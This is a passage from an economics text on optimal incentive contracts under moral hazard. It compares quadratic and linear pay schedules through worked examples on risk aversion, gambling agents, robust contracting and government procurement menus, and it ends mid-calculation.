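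The left side is the money needed to raise the agent's utility by one unit at output y. The right side is what that unit is worth to the principal, which is λ for making the agent more willing to accept the contract, plus μ times the score for changing his incentive to work. If μ were zero, pay would be flat and the agent would bear no risk, but he would do no work. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive.

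The previous section's formula for an agent who either works or shirks is a simpler version of this condition. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) remarks that the result is odd because the principal pays as if she were inferring effort from output, although she already knows what effort her contract will induce.

With normal noise, the score is (y − e)/σ², which is linear in output, so any curvature in pay must come from the agent's utility.

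### Square-root utility

Suppose u(w) = 2√w and effort costs c e²/2. Then 1/u′(w) is √w, and the condition becomes

√w(y) = λ + μ(y − e)/σ².

The agent's utility from pay is twice this, so each extra unit of effort raises his expected utility by 2μ/σ². He chooses e only if that equals his marginal cost, c e, so μ = c e σ²/2 and

w(y) = (λ + (c e/2)(y − e))².

The agent's pay is quadratic in output, but his utility from that pay is linear in output, so extra noise in output neither helps nor hurts him.

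Average utility from pay is 2λ, which must cover the effort cost and the outside option U. The participation constraint therefore fixes

λ = (U + c e²/2)/2.

By the variance identity, average pay is λ² + c²e²σ²/4. The second term is the price of making the agent bear risk. The principal maximizes e minus average pay, so her best effort level satisfies

c e λ + c² e σ²/2 = 1.

With c = 1, σ = 1 and U = 4, effort is about 0.394 and pay is about (1.961 + 0.197y)².

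| Output | Pay | Utility from pay |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.11 | 3.529 |
| 0 | 3.85 | 3.922 |
| 1 | 4.66 | 4.316 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 4.710 |

Average pay is 4.195, far more than the agent's effort adds, so the job must also bring in revenue that doesn't depend on his effort. Suppose this base revenue is 5. The principal then earns 1.198, compared with 1 if she paid a flat wage of 4 and the agent did nothing. If she could observe effort, she would ask for effort of 0.486 and earn 1.246.

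The linear schedule 3.882 + 0.795y does almost as well. It induces the same effort and costs only about 0.0002 more on average, roughly a thousandth of what the principal gains from using incentives at all. At this level of pay, the noise moves the agent's income by about a fifth, and the curve is nearly straight over that short range.

The schedule would also stay quadratic if the cost of effort were some other convex function ψ(e). The only change to the slope inside the brackets would be ψ′(e)/2 in place of c e/2, so pay would still be the square of a straight line.

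Holmstrom's example has the same structure. A machine's running time x is exponentially distributed, with a mean determined by a repairman's effort a. The repairman has utility 2√w and an effort cost of a², which corresponds to c = 2. With λ = 1/2, the best pay is (1/4 + x/2)². Effort is 1/2, but would be 1 if the principal could observe it. Because effort is hidden, welfare, with the repairman's utility weighted by λ, falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmstrom says that convex pay may look surprising when the agent dislikes risk, but isn't exceptional. Other examples give concave, linear or two-peaked schedules.

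### Scaling pay for an agent who values money less and less

In the base model, the principal could add a constant to every payment without changing effort. Here a larger constant makes the agent richer, so the same bonus motivates him less. Multiplying every payment by t multiplies both the square root of pay and effort by √t. If the principal halved all payments in the example with U = 4, effort would fall from 0.394 to 0.279. The agent's payoff would fall from 4 to about 2.8, so he would refuse the contract.

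Bargaining power now also affects effort. With a base revenue of 5, the principal can give the agent a payoff of up to about 4.55 before she loses money. At that payoff the best effort is only 0.356, even though pay rises slightly more steeply at the intended output. The principal asks for less effort because a better-paid agent costs more to motivate.

### Very low outputs

The pay formula fails when output is low enough. In the example, the square root of pay is set to 1.961 + 0.197y, which is negative when output is below about −10. A square root can't be negative, and squaring the expression anyway would make pay rise as output fell. An output that low is more than ten standard deviations below what the agent intends, so the principal could ignore the problem in practice.

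Under normal noise, very low output is extremely strong evidence that the agent shirked. Mirrlees showed in the 1970s how a principal could, in theory, exploit this by paying a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff, and imposing a terrible penalty if it does. An agent who works hard almost never suffers the penalty, while one who shirks is many times more likely to. As the principal lowers the cutoff and increases the penalty, the result gets as close as she likes to the first best but never reaches it, so no best contract exists. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic.

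The argument requires unlimited penalties, but an agent with utility 2√w can't be worse off than with zero pay, so the principal cannot threaten him with them. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) gives pay formulas for several common utility functions when pay has a floor. This agent's pay is the same square as before where the bracket is positive, and zero elsewhere.

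The floor matters when the agent has a poor outside option. Suppose U is zero, with c and σ still equal to 1. Participation no longer binds, so λ is zero. The principal pays e²(y − e)² when output exceeds the level e she wants, and nothing otherwise. Output exceeds e half the time, which gives the agent just enough reason to choose e. Average pay is e²/2, so the principal does best with e = 1, paying (y − 1)² for outputs above 1. She earns 0.5 and the agent keeps a rent of about 0.298.

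The curvature of that schedule is 2, twice the curvature of the effort cost. A risk-neutral agent would produce without limit, but the square-root agent stops at 1 because each further unit of money matters less to him. If the principal could use only a schedule that was linear above some threshold, she would earn about 0.486. Curvature adds about 3 per cent to her earnings here, much more than when U was 4, because the agent's income now varies widely relative to its average.

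Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, study minimum payments more generally, for a principal who wants a given level of effort. If the minimum rules out the schedule she would otherwise choose, she pays exactly the minimum over a range of low outputs and follows Holmstrom's condition above that range. The contract resembles a stock option, which pays nothing until the share price passes a threshold. When the participation constraint doesn't bind, she offers no performance pay below the output at which extra effort makes the most difference, which is the intended output if the noise is normal.

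One example is a retail chain that pays the minimum wage plus a commission on sales above a threshold. If the minimum wage rises and the chain pays workers just enough to keep them from leaving, it should raise the threshold and pay a higher commission above it, so workers at some sales levels earn less than before. If workers earn more than they need to stay, the chain should pay them more at every sales level. In both cases, the higher minimum weakens the incentive to work, and the chain has to restore it with steeper rewards.

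Improving the workers' outside option has nearly the opposite effect. When the option is just good enough to affect the contract, a further small improvement leads the employer to lower the threshold and make pay rise less steeply above it. At very high outputs, a worker with better alternatives can earn less.

### Other attitudes to money

Holmstrom's condition gives quadratic pay only for a particular degree of risk aversion. When the floor on pay doesn't bind, Azevedo and Wolff's formulas imply the following schedules, where z is λ plus μ times the score and w₀ is the agent's existing wealth.

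| Utility from total wealth W | Best pay | Shape with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2√W | z² − w₀ | quadratic |
| log W | z − w₀ | straight line |
| −1/W | √z − w₀ | concave |
| −exp(−αW)/α | (log z)/α − w₀ | concave |

This is because the cost of giving the agent an extra unit of utility rises with wealth at a different rate for each utility function. For a square-root agent, it rises with the square root of wealth, so large rewards remain fairly cheap. For a logarithmic agent, it rises in proportion to wealth. For the agents in the last two rows, it rises faster still, so the principal economizes on large rewards.

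With logarithmic utility and a floor at zero, pay is zero up to a threshold output and linear above it. Azevedo and Wolff show that this form also holds for exponential, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions of output, because their scores are linear too. When very low outputs cannot occur, the threshold sometimes disappears and pay is linear throughout.

The main example is a worker with $50,000 in savings, logarithmic utility and a cost proportional to the square of effort. The worker chooses an average output of around $100,000, with a standard deviation of $50,000. For every positive outside wage illustrated, up to $50,000, the best pay follows a straight line above a threshold. The best salary is never quadratic in this example, even though the effort cost is.

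The formula fails at an outside wage of −$1,000. It would pay nothing until output came fairly close to the target, and the worker would do just as well to exert almost no effort. The principal then has to change the schedule to rule out that large deviation as well as small ones, which makes the upper part visibly curved. A better outside option lowers the output at which pay starts, which makes giving up less tempting. Azevedo and Wolff prove that the principal needs to check only small deviations when the outside option is high enough.

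The shape of pay depends just as much on the noise. If output followed a Student t distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails, the score would return towards zero at both extremes. An extremely high output would then suggest luck more than effort, and a schedule based on the score would pay less for it than for a moderately high one.

### Constant risk aversion and the price of curvature

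Economists often assume instead that the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that his dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on his wealth. They usually also measure effort cost in money. His utility is then

−exp(−r(w − c e²/2)),

where r measures risk aversion. This assumption restores one feature of the base model, since adding a constant to pay no longer changes effort. It also makes quadratic pay easy to analyse.

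Suppose the principal pays k y²/2. To find what that is worth to the agent, take the average of exp(−r k y²/2) over normal noise. It equals

(1 + r k σ²)^(−1/2) exp(−r k e²/(2(1 + r k σ²))).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by −r gives the certain payment that he would value equally:

(k/(1 + r k σ²)) e²/2 + ln(1 + r k σ²)/(2r).

Only the first term depends on effort. The agent therefore behaves like a risk-neutral agent facing the smaller curvature k/(1 + r k σ²). More effort moves him to a steeper part of the curve, where luck has a larger effect on his pay, so he discounts the reward for the added risk.

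To match the effort cost, the principal needs this effective curvature to equal c, which requires

k = c/(1 − r c σ²).

As r c σ² approaches 1, the required curvature grows without limit. Beyond that point no quadratic schedule can match the cost, because the effective curvature stays below 1/(rσ²) however large k is.

With r = 0.5, c = 1, σ = 1 and U = 0, matching requires k = 2. At every effort level, the schedule is worth 0.693 more to the agent than his effort cost, so the principal deducts 0.693 and leaves him no rent. Average pay is then e² + 0.307, and her average profit is e − e² − 0.307. The agent is indifferent between effort levels, but even if he chooses 0.5, the effort that maximizes her profit, she loses 0.057 on average.

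If pay is linear with slope s, the agent chooses effort s/c and bears risk that costs him r s²σ²/2. The profit-maximizing slope is 1/(1 + r c σ²), which is 2/3 here. Effort is then also 2/3, and profit is 0.333, which is 0.39 higher than under the matched curve.

Less curvature does less damage, but none is better still. For a schedule with slope s at zero output and curvature k, the incentive constraint is

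(s + k e)/(1 + r k σ²) = c e.

The next table gives the best slope for several curvatures. The cost of risk is how much average pay must exceed the agent's effort cost for him to accept.

| Curvature k | Slope at zero s | Effort | Cost of risk | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.21 | 0.77 | 0.691 | 0.113 | 0.339 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.615 | 0.145 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.571 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
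| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.432 | −0.057 |

The best quadratic schedule in this family bends downwards for every positive r, c and σ. For any effort e, the cost of risk is lowest when 1 + r k σ² equals 1/(1 + r²c²e²σ²), which is always less than 1, so k is negative. In the example, the gain over the straight line is only 0.006. Pay starts to fall once output passes about 3.6, so an agent who could hide output above that level would do so.

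### Risk that rises with effort

The harm from convexity doesn't depend on exponential utility. Chaigneau (2010), in *Aversion to the variability of pay and optimal incentive contracts*, considers an agent who values average pay minus a multiple ω of its variance. The agent's effort cost is quadratic, and the noise can have any symmetric distribution. If the principal can set payments as low as she likes, offering this agent convex pay is never optimal.

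The proof rotates a convex schedule by 180 degrees around its value at the intended output, which makes it concave. Because the noise is symmetric, the new schedule has the same variance and the same average slope, but extra effort now makes pay safer instead of riskier. The agent therefore has more reason to work than the principal needs to give him, so she can reduce the variance by flattening the schedule until effort returns to its old level.

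For instance, let ω be 0.25, c and σ be 1, and the noise be normal. A curve with k = 0.5 and a slope of 0.8 at the intended output induces effort of 0.6, because the agent's dislike of the rising variance reduces the incentive by 0.2. The variance of pay is 0.765. After rotation, the same dislike adds 0.2, so the incentive becomes 1. The principal can bring it back to 0.6 by scaling the variable part of pay down by about a third, which cuts the variance to 0.319. A straight line that induces the same effort has a variance of 0.36.

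Chaigneau's result differs from the square-root example, where the noise was also symmetric but convex pay was best, because the two agents view gains and losses differently. For a given average pay, Chaigneau's agent dislikes pay above the average as much as pay that is equally far below it. The square-root agent minds the shortfall more, and a convex schedule protects him by concentrating the variation in his pay in high outcomes. Chaigneau leaves preferences like the square-root agent's for later work.

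The model also has an exception when payments have a high enough floor. The principal can then punish low output only by first raising pay above what the agent needs to accept the contract, so rewarding high output may be cheaper. Chaigneau finds it hard to explain without such a floor why firms give chief executives stock options, and suggests that favourable tax and accounting rules may be responsible.

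### Why the line survives

When an agent with exponential utility chooses effort only once, the best schedule is not linear. A slightly concave quadratic did better in the table, and Mirrlees's penalties would bring the principal close to the first-best surplus of 0.5. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) explains linear pay by giving the agent more choices, since a complicated schedule works only as long as he can't adjust his behaviour to exploit it.

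Holmström's example is a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. She has a reason to push sales into the next month if she has already passed the target, or if she is far short of it near the end of the month. A straight commission pays the same for one more sale however much she has already sold.

In the formal model, the agent works over a period of time and sees output as it accumulates. Because his utility is exponential, past luck doesn't change how he feels about future risk. Because his effort cost is in money, past luck also doesn't change how he weighs pay against work. The principal therefore faces the same problem at each moment and gives the same incentive each time. These incentives add up to final pay that is linear in total output, with a slope of 1/(1 + r c σ²) when effort cost is quadratic. Total output is still normally distributed, as it was when the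 agent chose effort once, but the severe penalties no longer work.

A quadratic schedule would make the agent's incentive depend on his progress, so his effort would vary with his luck, as it did for the risk-neutral driver who checked the weather before starting work.

The linear result requires exponential utility, an effort cost in money, normal noise and continuous time. Edmans and Gabaix, in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, object that most effort, such as giving up leisure, involves no spending. In their model, which they summarize in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts* (2011), the agent sees the noise in each period before he acts. If the principal wants the same effort whatever the noise, the agent's utility from pay must rise with output at a rate equal to the marginal cost of that effort, at every level of output.

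For an agent who values pay at 2√w, that condition gives

w(y) = ((c e y + K)/2)²,

where participation fixes K. It is the same quadratic schedule as before, but it no longer relies on normal noise, as long as output never falls so low that the bracket becomes negative. The square-root agent's effort doesn't swing with his luck, because his utility is linear in output. If effort cost is in money, the same method gives a straight line.

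Edmans and Gabaix start from a given level of effort, but a principal may prefer to let effort vary with the agent's luck. *Optimal Contract Design with Quadratic Effort Cost* covers that choice in continuous time. If σ = 1, the best pay C for final output x satisfies

U_P(x − C) − c U_P′(x − C)/U_A′(C) = l,

where U_P and U_A are the utilities of the principal and the agent, and participation determines the constant l. Earlier work had derived a contract of this kind on the assumption that a certain differential equation has a smooth solution. The paper proves that it does when effort cost is quadratic, so the contract is optimal. The proof requires a principal whose utility behaves roughly like an exponential function, and an agent whose marginal utility stays between two positive limits.

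Square-root utility breaks the second condition at very low and very high pay, but the formula is still informative in between. For a nearly risk-neutral principal it reduces to

c/U_A′(C) = x − C − l.

The left side is again proportional to the cost of giving the agent a unit of utility, but it now rises linearly with what the principal keeps rather than with the score. With U_A(C) = 2√C, the slope of pay is 1/(1 + c/(2√C)). The table compares this schedule, for c = 1, with the earlier one, (1.961 + 0.197y)², under which effort is always 0.39.

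| Pay | Slope if effort is chosen once | Slope if effort can vary | Effort near the end if it can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

Both schedules are convex, and they have nearly the same slope around a pay of 4, where the agent in the example usually ends up. The quadratic schedule keeps getting steeper, so at high outputs the principal pays more for each extra unit than it brings in. In the schedule for variable effort, the slope rises towards 1 but never exceeds it, because a lucky agent has become expensive to motivate and the principal lets him work less.

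## An agent who can gamble

Under a convex schedule, average pay rises when output varies more. If the variation comes from the weather, the principal can work out the extra pay and deduct it in advance. But if the agent controls the variation, he will add as much of it as he can. This is the strongest theoretical objection to quadratic pay, and it applies even when the principal knows the agent's effort cost exactly.

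In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) add gambling to a standard model of hidden effort. They cite a 2009 statement by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that pay practices at some banks had led to excessive risk-taking and contributed to their losses.

### How gambling straightens the curve

In the model, the agent accepts the contract and chooses his effort, which produces an intermediate output that only he sees. He can then exchange this output, at no cost, for any gamble whose average equals it. The principal sees the final output and pays the agent according to it. A fund manager on an annual bonus is in this position, since he knows by autumn how the year is going and can still move into riskier investments.

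Suppose output must lie between 0 and 2, the schedule pays x²/2 for output x, and effort costs the agent half the square of mean output. If his intermediate output is 1 and he does nothing more, he receives 0.5. If he instead gambles at even odds between outputs of 0 and 2, he receives 0 or 2, for an average of 1. From any intermediate output x, he can gamble so that he reaches 2 with probability x/2 and otherwise ends at 0, and his pay then averages x.

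Gambling turns the x²/2 payment schedule into a straight line with a slope of 1 and no fee. The agent chooses a mean output of 1 and expects to be paid 1, so the principal's expected profit is zero. Without gambling, the same schedule would earn her 1/2. The half share earns her 1/4 whether or not he can gamble.

Wherever a schedule dips below a straight line between two of its points, the agent can likewise gamble between those points and earn, on average, the pay on the line. His expected pay therefore follows the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the schedule. If the principal offered that curve directly, the agent would work just as hard and have no reason to gamble. She would do equally well if both were risk-neutral, and better if either disliked risk. She can therefore limit her search to schedules that give the agent no reason to gamble, a restriction that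 Barron and colleagues call the no-gaming constraint.

A smaller curve, x²/4, can match the half share in this example, because gambling turns it into x/2, which also earns the principal 1/4 on average. But she then receives an output of 2 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Her profit from this curve also depends on how large a gamble the agent can take. If he could reach an output of 4, gambling would turn x²/4 into x and her profit would be zero, while the half share would still earn her 1/4.

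Schedules that bend downwards also deter gambling, but they pay relatively well for low output. Barron and colleagues prove that a straight line does at least as well when the agent is risk-neutral and pay has a floor. Replacing a downward-bending schedule with a suitable line moves pay from low outputs to high ones, which gives the agent more reason to work and makes the principal's income steadier. The principal would like to concentrate pay on the highest outputs, but then the agent would gamble. The line remains optimal even for a principal who likes risk, because an agent on a straight line is willing to take whatever gambles she prefers.

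A linear schedule costs the principal more if output can be negative. She can't pay nothing for all negative output, because this would put an upward bend in the schedule. If the lowest possible output is −L, pay has to start rising from there, so a slope of s costs her an extra sL. In the example, the best slope falls from 1/2 to (1 − L)/2, and profit falls to (1 − L)²/4. With L = 0.5 she earns 0.0625, and with L = 1 she does best to offer no incentive.

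Barron and colleagues also find that, under mild conditions, a linear payment schedule is best when the agent chooses how risky a project is before, rather than after, he learns how well it is going. The same mathematics applies to sales staff who shift the timing of deals.

### Where quadratic pay survives gambling

When ability was hidden and uniformly distributed, the best schedule was x²/4, which earned the principal 0.667. If those agents could gamble between 0 and 2, each would in effect face the schedule x/2 and exert effort of 1/2. The principal's profit would drop to 0.5, the same as if she paid nothing. The equivalent menu of straight lines would still earn her 0.667, because an agent who has already chosen his line gains nothing by gambling. In that model, the possibility of gambling is a reason to offer the menu instead of the curve, if agents can pay the fees.

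Gambling may also cost the agent something, say g/2 times the gamble's variance, with g between 0 and 1. Under a schedule with curvature k, the gamble raises his average pay by k/2 times its variance, so he gambles only if k is greater than g. Barron and colleagues show that the principal should use as much curvature as she can without inducing him to gamble. The best schedule is a straight line plus the function that measures the cost of gambling. Here that schedule is exactly quadratic, with k = g.

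With effort cost x²/2 and no other noise, her profit is 1/(2(2 − g)), the same as with curvature g when output was certain. At g = 0.5 she earns 0.333. As g approaches 1, the agent's total cost approaches half the average of x², as if each output had its own convex cost, and her profit approaches 1/2. If the cost of gambling instead falls toward zero, the best schedule approaches a straight line.

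If the agent is risk-averse, the no-gaming constraint applies to his utility from pay, so pay can still be convex in output. When the participation constraint determined pay for the agent with square-root utility, the quadratic schedule made his utility linear in output. He therefore gains nothing by gambling, and the schedule remains optimal.

Square-root utility is a borderline case. Suppose instead that the agent's utility is proportional to pay raised to the power 2/3, so he is less averse to risk. With normal noise, Holmstrom's condition would make pay the cube of a straight line in output. The agent's utility would then curve upwards in output, and he would gamble. To prevent this, the principal makes the agent's utility linear in output, so pay becomes a straight line raised to the power 3/2. With logarithmic utility, Holmstrom's condition gives linear pay, and the agent dislikes gambling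 under it.

The constraint has more effect when pay has a floor and the agent's outside option is poor. The square-root agent with no outside option received (y − 1)² for outputs above 1 and nothing below. If he could gamble, he would have a strong reason to do so at an output just under 1. Barron and colleagues show that the principal must then make the agent's utility rise in a straight line from the lowest possible output to at least the intended output.

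### When the principal wants more risk

Some principals worry that the agent will take too little risk. Chade and Swinkels (2025), in *Initiative*, give the example of academics, who can usually find a safe project that leads to a publishable paper. Their universities may prefer them to try something that will probably fail but would matter more if it worked.

In one of their examples, output can be low, middle or high. A safe project gives the middle output for certain and takes no effort. On a risky project, an agent who works has an equal chance of each output. If he doesn't work, the chances are 3/4 for low, 1/6 for middle and 1/12 for high. His utility from pay w is √(2w), effort lowers his utility by 1, and his outside option gives him a utility of 1. The table shows the cheapest pay schedule that gets him to work on the risky project.

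| Output | Pay if the principal can forbid the safe project | Pay if she cannot tell which project he chose |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| High | 4.34 | 9.57 |
| Average | 2.63 | 3.42 |

The middle output is evidence that the agent worked, so a principal who can forbid the safe project rewards it well. But the safe project produces the middle output too. If she can't see which project he chose, she has to pay much less for that output and put most of the reward on high output. If the three outputs are equally spaced, pay changes from concave to convex in output.

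In the general model, the pay condition from the previous section gains one term:

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ f_e(y)/f(y) − η f_s(y)/f(y).

Here f_s(y) is the density of output under the safe project, and η measures how much the principal would save if she didn't have to discourage that project. Under one condition on these densities, the need for initiative raises pay for low and high outputs and lowers it in between. With square-root utility, and with output measured on a scale that makes the score linear, it adds a convex function to the agent's utility from pay. In the 2026 version, Chade and Swinkels describe the general tendency as flatter incentives at low outcomes and steeper ones at high outcomes.

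The pattern has exceptions. Discouraging the safe project can weaken the incentive to work, in which case the principal may have to punish very low output more harshly than before. If it strengthens that incentive instead, she may pay less for very high output. The schedule in the model also need not be quadratic, since the added term can take many shapes.

Chade and Swinkels also assume that the agent can't gamble with the proceeds of the safe project. Suppose the outputs in the table are 0, 1 and 2. Under the last column, an agent who took the safe project and then gambled at even odds between 0 and 2 would get an average utility of 2.5 without working, compared with 1 from the risky project after the cost of effort. The case for convex pay therefore depends on the agent having to work to take useful risks.

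### When the principal does not know the agent's options

A principal who worries about gambling knows what to guard against, but the principal in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) knows only some of the agent's possible actions and suspects that there are others. She has no idea how likely these are, so she judges each schedule by the lowest average profit it could bring. Both sides are risk-neutral and pay can't be negative.

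Paying the agent a fixed share of output ties the principal's income to his. In Carroll's example, the agent gets a third of output, and one of his known actions would give him 400 after his costs. Any unknown action he prefers must be worth at least 400 to him, so he is paid at least that much on average. The principal keeps twice what she pays him, so she gets at least 800 on average.

Carroll proves that no other schedule guarantees the principal more than the best straight line. Under any schedule, each possible distribution of output gives a point on a plot of average output against average pay. The agent accepts only points that pay him at least what his known actions are worth to him. A straight line can be drawn that touches the set of points at the acceptable point worst for the principal and passes above the rest. If she offers that line as the contract, the agent receives at least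 as much as before at every output, and her guarantee is at least as high.

The next table applies this test to schedules from earlier sections. The principal knows that the agent can produce any output x from 0 to 2 at a cost of x²/2.

| Schedule | Profit if he has no other options | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| Half share: 0.5x | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Gentle curve: x/3 + x²/4 | 0.333 | 0.022 |
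| Matched curve: x²/2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.55 at x = 1 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| x − 0.45, never below zero | 0.450 | 0.015 |

Under the gentle curve, the agent's known actions are worth at most 0.111 to him. He would give them up for a free gamble with slightly more than one chance in fifteen of producing 2, which would leave the principal with about 0.022. Under the matched curve, his known actions are worth nothing to him, so she has no guarantee. By making pay follow cost, she saves the rent that would have kept him from switching to something less useful to her.

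This argument counts against the bonus and the debt contract as well as the curves. It also counts against schedules that bend downwards, because the unknown actions may include less risky ones. Carroll warns more generally in a textbook chapter that when a principal tailors pay to a model that turns out to be wrong, "things can go haywire." But the worst case is a severe test, and a principal who thought unknown actions unlikely could reasonably prefer the gentle curve.

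Suppose instead that she knows every action's cost and average output, but nothing else about the distribution of output. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* reports a 2019 result that a linear contract again gives the best guarantee. The half share now guarantees the full 0.25, because under a linear contract the agent cares only about average output. A quadratic schedule requires her to know the variance as well. If she does, and effort doesn't change it, this objection to the quadratic schedule no longer applies.

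### Unknown shocks and unknown beliefs

When the agent sees a shock to output before he works, Carroll and Meng's case for constant incentives requires a known lower limit on the shock but no upper one. Without a lower limit, the principal can't guarantee any profit from incentives.

Even then, the best schedule isn't a straight line. Suppose the shock averages zero and is never below −0.4, and effort x costs x²/2. The best line, which pays 0.3(y + 0.4), guarantees the principal a profit of 0.09. She can guarantee 0.18 by paying 0.6y + 0.06 when that amount is positive and nothing otherwise. The flat part removes the rent that the line would give an agent with the worst possible shock.

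If she also knows that the shock never exceeds 0.4, she can do even better by asking for more effort when the shock is good. In Carroll and Meng's solution, effort rises from about 0.44 at the worst shock to the first-best level of 1 at the best, and she is guaranteed about 0.197. Pay is convex, but its slope rises exponentially with output. With these limits, no quadratic schedule guarantees more than 0.18, even with a floor. Carroll and Meng concede that their case for constant incentives may depend on "a very particular combination of assumptions."

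Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, studies a principal who doesn't know what the agent believes about output. In one example, output lies between 0 and 160. Low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 8 and 20, and both sides agree that these efforts produce average outputs of 40, 80 and 120. The principal thinks these outputs are certain, but the agent may believe that output follows any distribution with the same averages. Paying the agent 3/10 of output gets him to choose high effort whatever he believes, and leaves the principal with 84.

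If she knew that he shared her beliefs, she could offer y²/640, pay 22.5 for high effort and keep 97.5. But he might believe that low effort has a one-in-four chance of producing 160 and otherwise produces nothing. He would then expect 10 from low effort, and might expect only 2.5 from high effort after its cost. If he chose low effort, she would keep 37.5. Among schedules proportional to y², y²/400 gives the best guarantee, which is only 64.

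The best contract in this model is sometimes a line with a floor at zero. If medium effort costs 5 instead of 8, the principal has to offer a share of 3/8 to be sure of high effort, which leaves her with 75. She can guarantee 80 by paying y − 80 when that is positive and nothing otherwise. The agent may then choose medium or high effort, but never low. This contract stops working if output can reach 250, because an agent who hopes for that outcome could expect 27.2 from low effort and only 20 from high effort. Rosenthal proves that straight-line contracts are best when possible outputs extend far enough above and below the averages.

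Rosenthal's agent can't gamble, so the objection to curved payment schedules differs from Barron and colleagues'. Under a curved schedule, the agent's effort depends on how variable he thinks output is. A principal who knows the agent's beliefs can allow for this, just as she could correct for noise of known variance.

A linear payment schedule isn't always best under the worst-case test. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) considers an agent who investigates projects one at a time and then presents the best result. The principal knows of only one project. Suppose that project costs the agent 10 to investigate and is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. She can pay him the amount by which the result's value exceeds 80. On average, this just covers his cost and leaves her with 40. He will settle for a safe, free alternative only if it is worth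 more than 80, in which case she gets 80.

No linear share guarantees the principal more than 30 here, because a share tempts the agent to stop at a modest but certain result. The contract that pays him only above a threshold works because it makes him willing to keep looking for something better. That contract is convex, but it is a debt contract rather than a quadratic schedule.

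## Public procurement and simple menus

Governments buy ships, roads and power without being able to predict suppliers' costs or see their efforts to reduce them. In this setting, output is the reduction in cost. Economists have studied curved payment schedules and quadratic effort cost more closely in procurement than in any other setting, and have calculated how much a buyer loses by replacing the best curved schedule with two simple contracts.

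The standard model comes from Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*. A supplier has an innate cost β, which is what the item would cost if the supplier made no effort to save. Effort e lowers the cost that the government sees to

C = β − e.

The effort e costs the supplier c e²/2 in ways that never appear in the accounts, such as managers' time. The government knows neither β nor e.

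Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays C, whatever it turns out to be, so the supplier has no reason to save. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum P and the supplier keeps P − C. This is again the straight line with a slope of 1, so it restores full effort. Cost-sharing contracts lie between these extremes and let the supplier keep a fraction of each saving.

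### The best curve

Suppose the government is buying a ship. Its innate cost, in millions, is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 120, and c is 0.1. Full effort cuts the cost by 10 and costs the supplier 5, for a net gain of 5.

The trade-off between effort and rent is the one from the hidden-ability model, with a low innate cost in place of high ability, so the government asks for full effort only from the cheapest supplier. The best effort is 110 − β, falling to zero at an innate cost of 110 and staying there. On top of reimbursing C, the government pays a fee of

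(110 − C)²/40

if C is below 110, and no fee otherwise. With x = 110 − C as output, this is the earlier schedule x²/4 multiplied by c.

| Innate cost | Effort | Realised cost | Fee | Total payment | Rent | Share of savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 100% |
| 102.5 | 7.5 | 95 | 5.63 | 100.63 | 2.81 | 75% |
| 105 | 5 | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 107.5 | 2.5 | 105 | 0.63 | 105.63 | 0.31 | 25% |
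| 110 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 0% |

Total payment is a convex function of realised cost, with a slope of zero at a cost of 90 and one at a cost of 110. Compared with pure reimbursement, the government saves nothing on the cheapest supplier, which keeps the whole gain from its effort as rent. The largest saving is 2.5, on a supplier with an innate cost of 105.

The government can offer the curve as a menu of cost-sharing contracts, one for each row and each value between rows. The supplier in the third row picks a contract that reimburses its cost and adds 2.5, plus half of any saving below 100 or minus half of any overrun. The first row is a fixed price of 100 and the last is pure reimbursement. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe their 1986 result as a linear rule for sharing overruns.

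### The highest-cost supplier sets the price

The model assumes that the government must have the ship, so it cannot turn away costly suppliers as an employer can turn away less able workers. A supplier with an innate cost of 120 can deliver for 110 at an effort cost of 5, so if the government offers only a fixed price, the price must be at least 115 to cover both. Every other supplier also receives 115, and the cheapest earns a rent of 20.

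Pure reimbursement would cost the government 110 on average. The fixed price gets full effort from every supplier but costs 5 more. It is cheaper than reimbursement only if the range of innate costs is narrower than 10, which is twice the net gain from full effort.

Adding a reimbursement option solves this problem because it keeps the highest-cost suppliers without paying them any rent. The government can then set the fixed price to suit a lower-cost supplier. If every supplier could earn a profit of 1 elsewhere, the government would add 1 to every payment in the menu, and the reimbursement option would become a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract.

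As in the hidden-ability model, the government could shrink the curved fee without violating the participation constraint, but halving the fee at every realised cost would cut the average saving from 0.83 to 0.46.

### What two contracts can achieve

Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, showed that when effort cost is quadratic and innate cost is uniformly distributed, the government can secure at least three quarters of the saving from the best menu by offering only the two extreme contracts, a fixed price and cost reimbursement.

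To see where the figure comes from, let v be the net gain from full effort, 1/(2c), and let Δ be the width of the range of innate costs. Suppose the fixed price just satisfies a supplier whose innate cost is m above the lowest. The price is then m − v above the lowest innate cost. On a supplier whose innate cost is u above the lowest, the government saves u − m + v compared with reimbursement. Adding this up for u from 0 to m and dividing by Δ gives an average saving of

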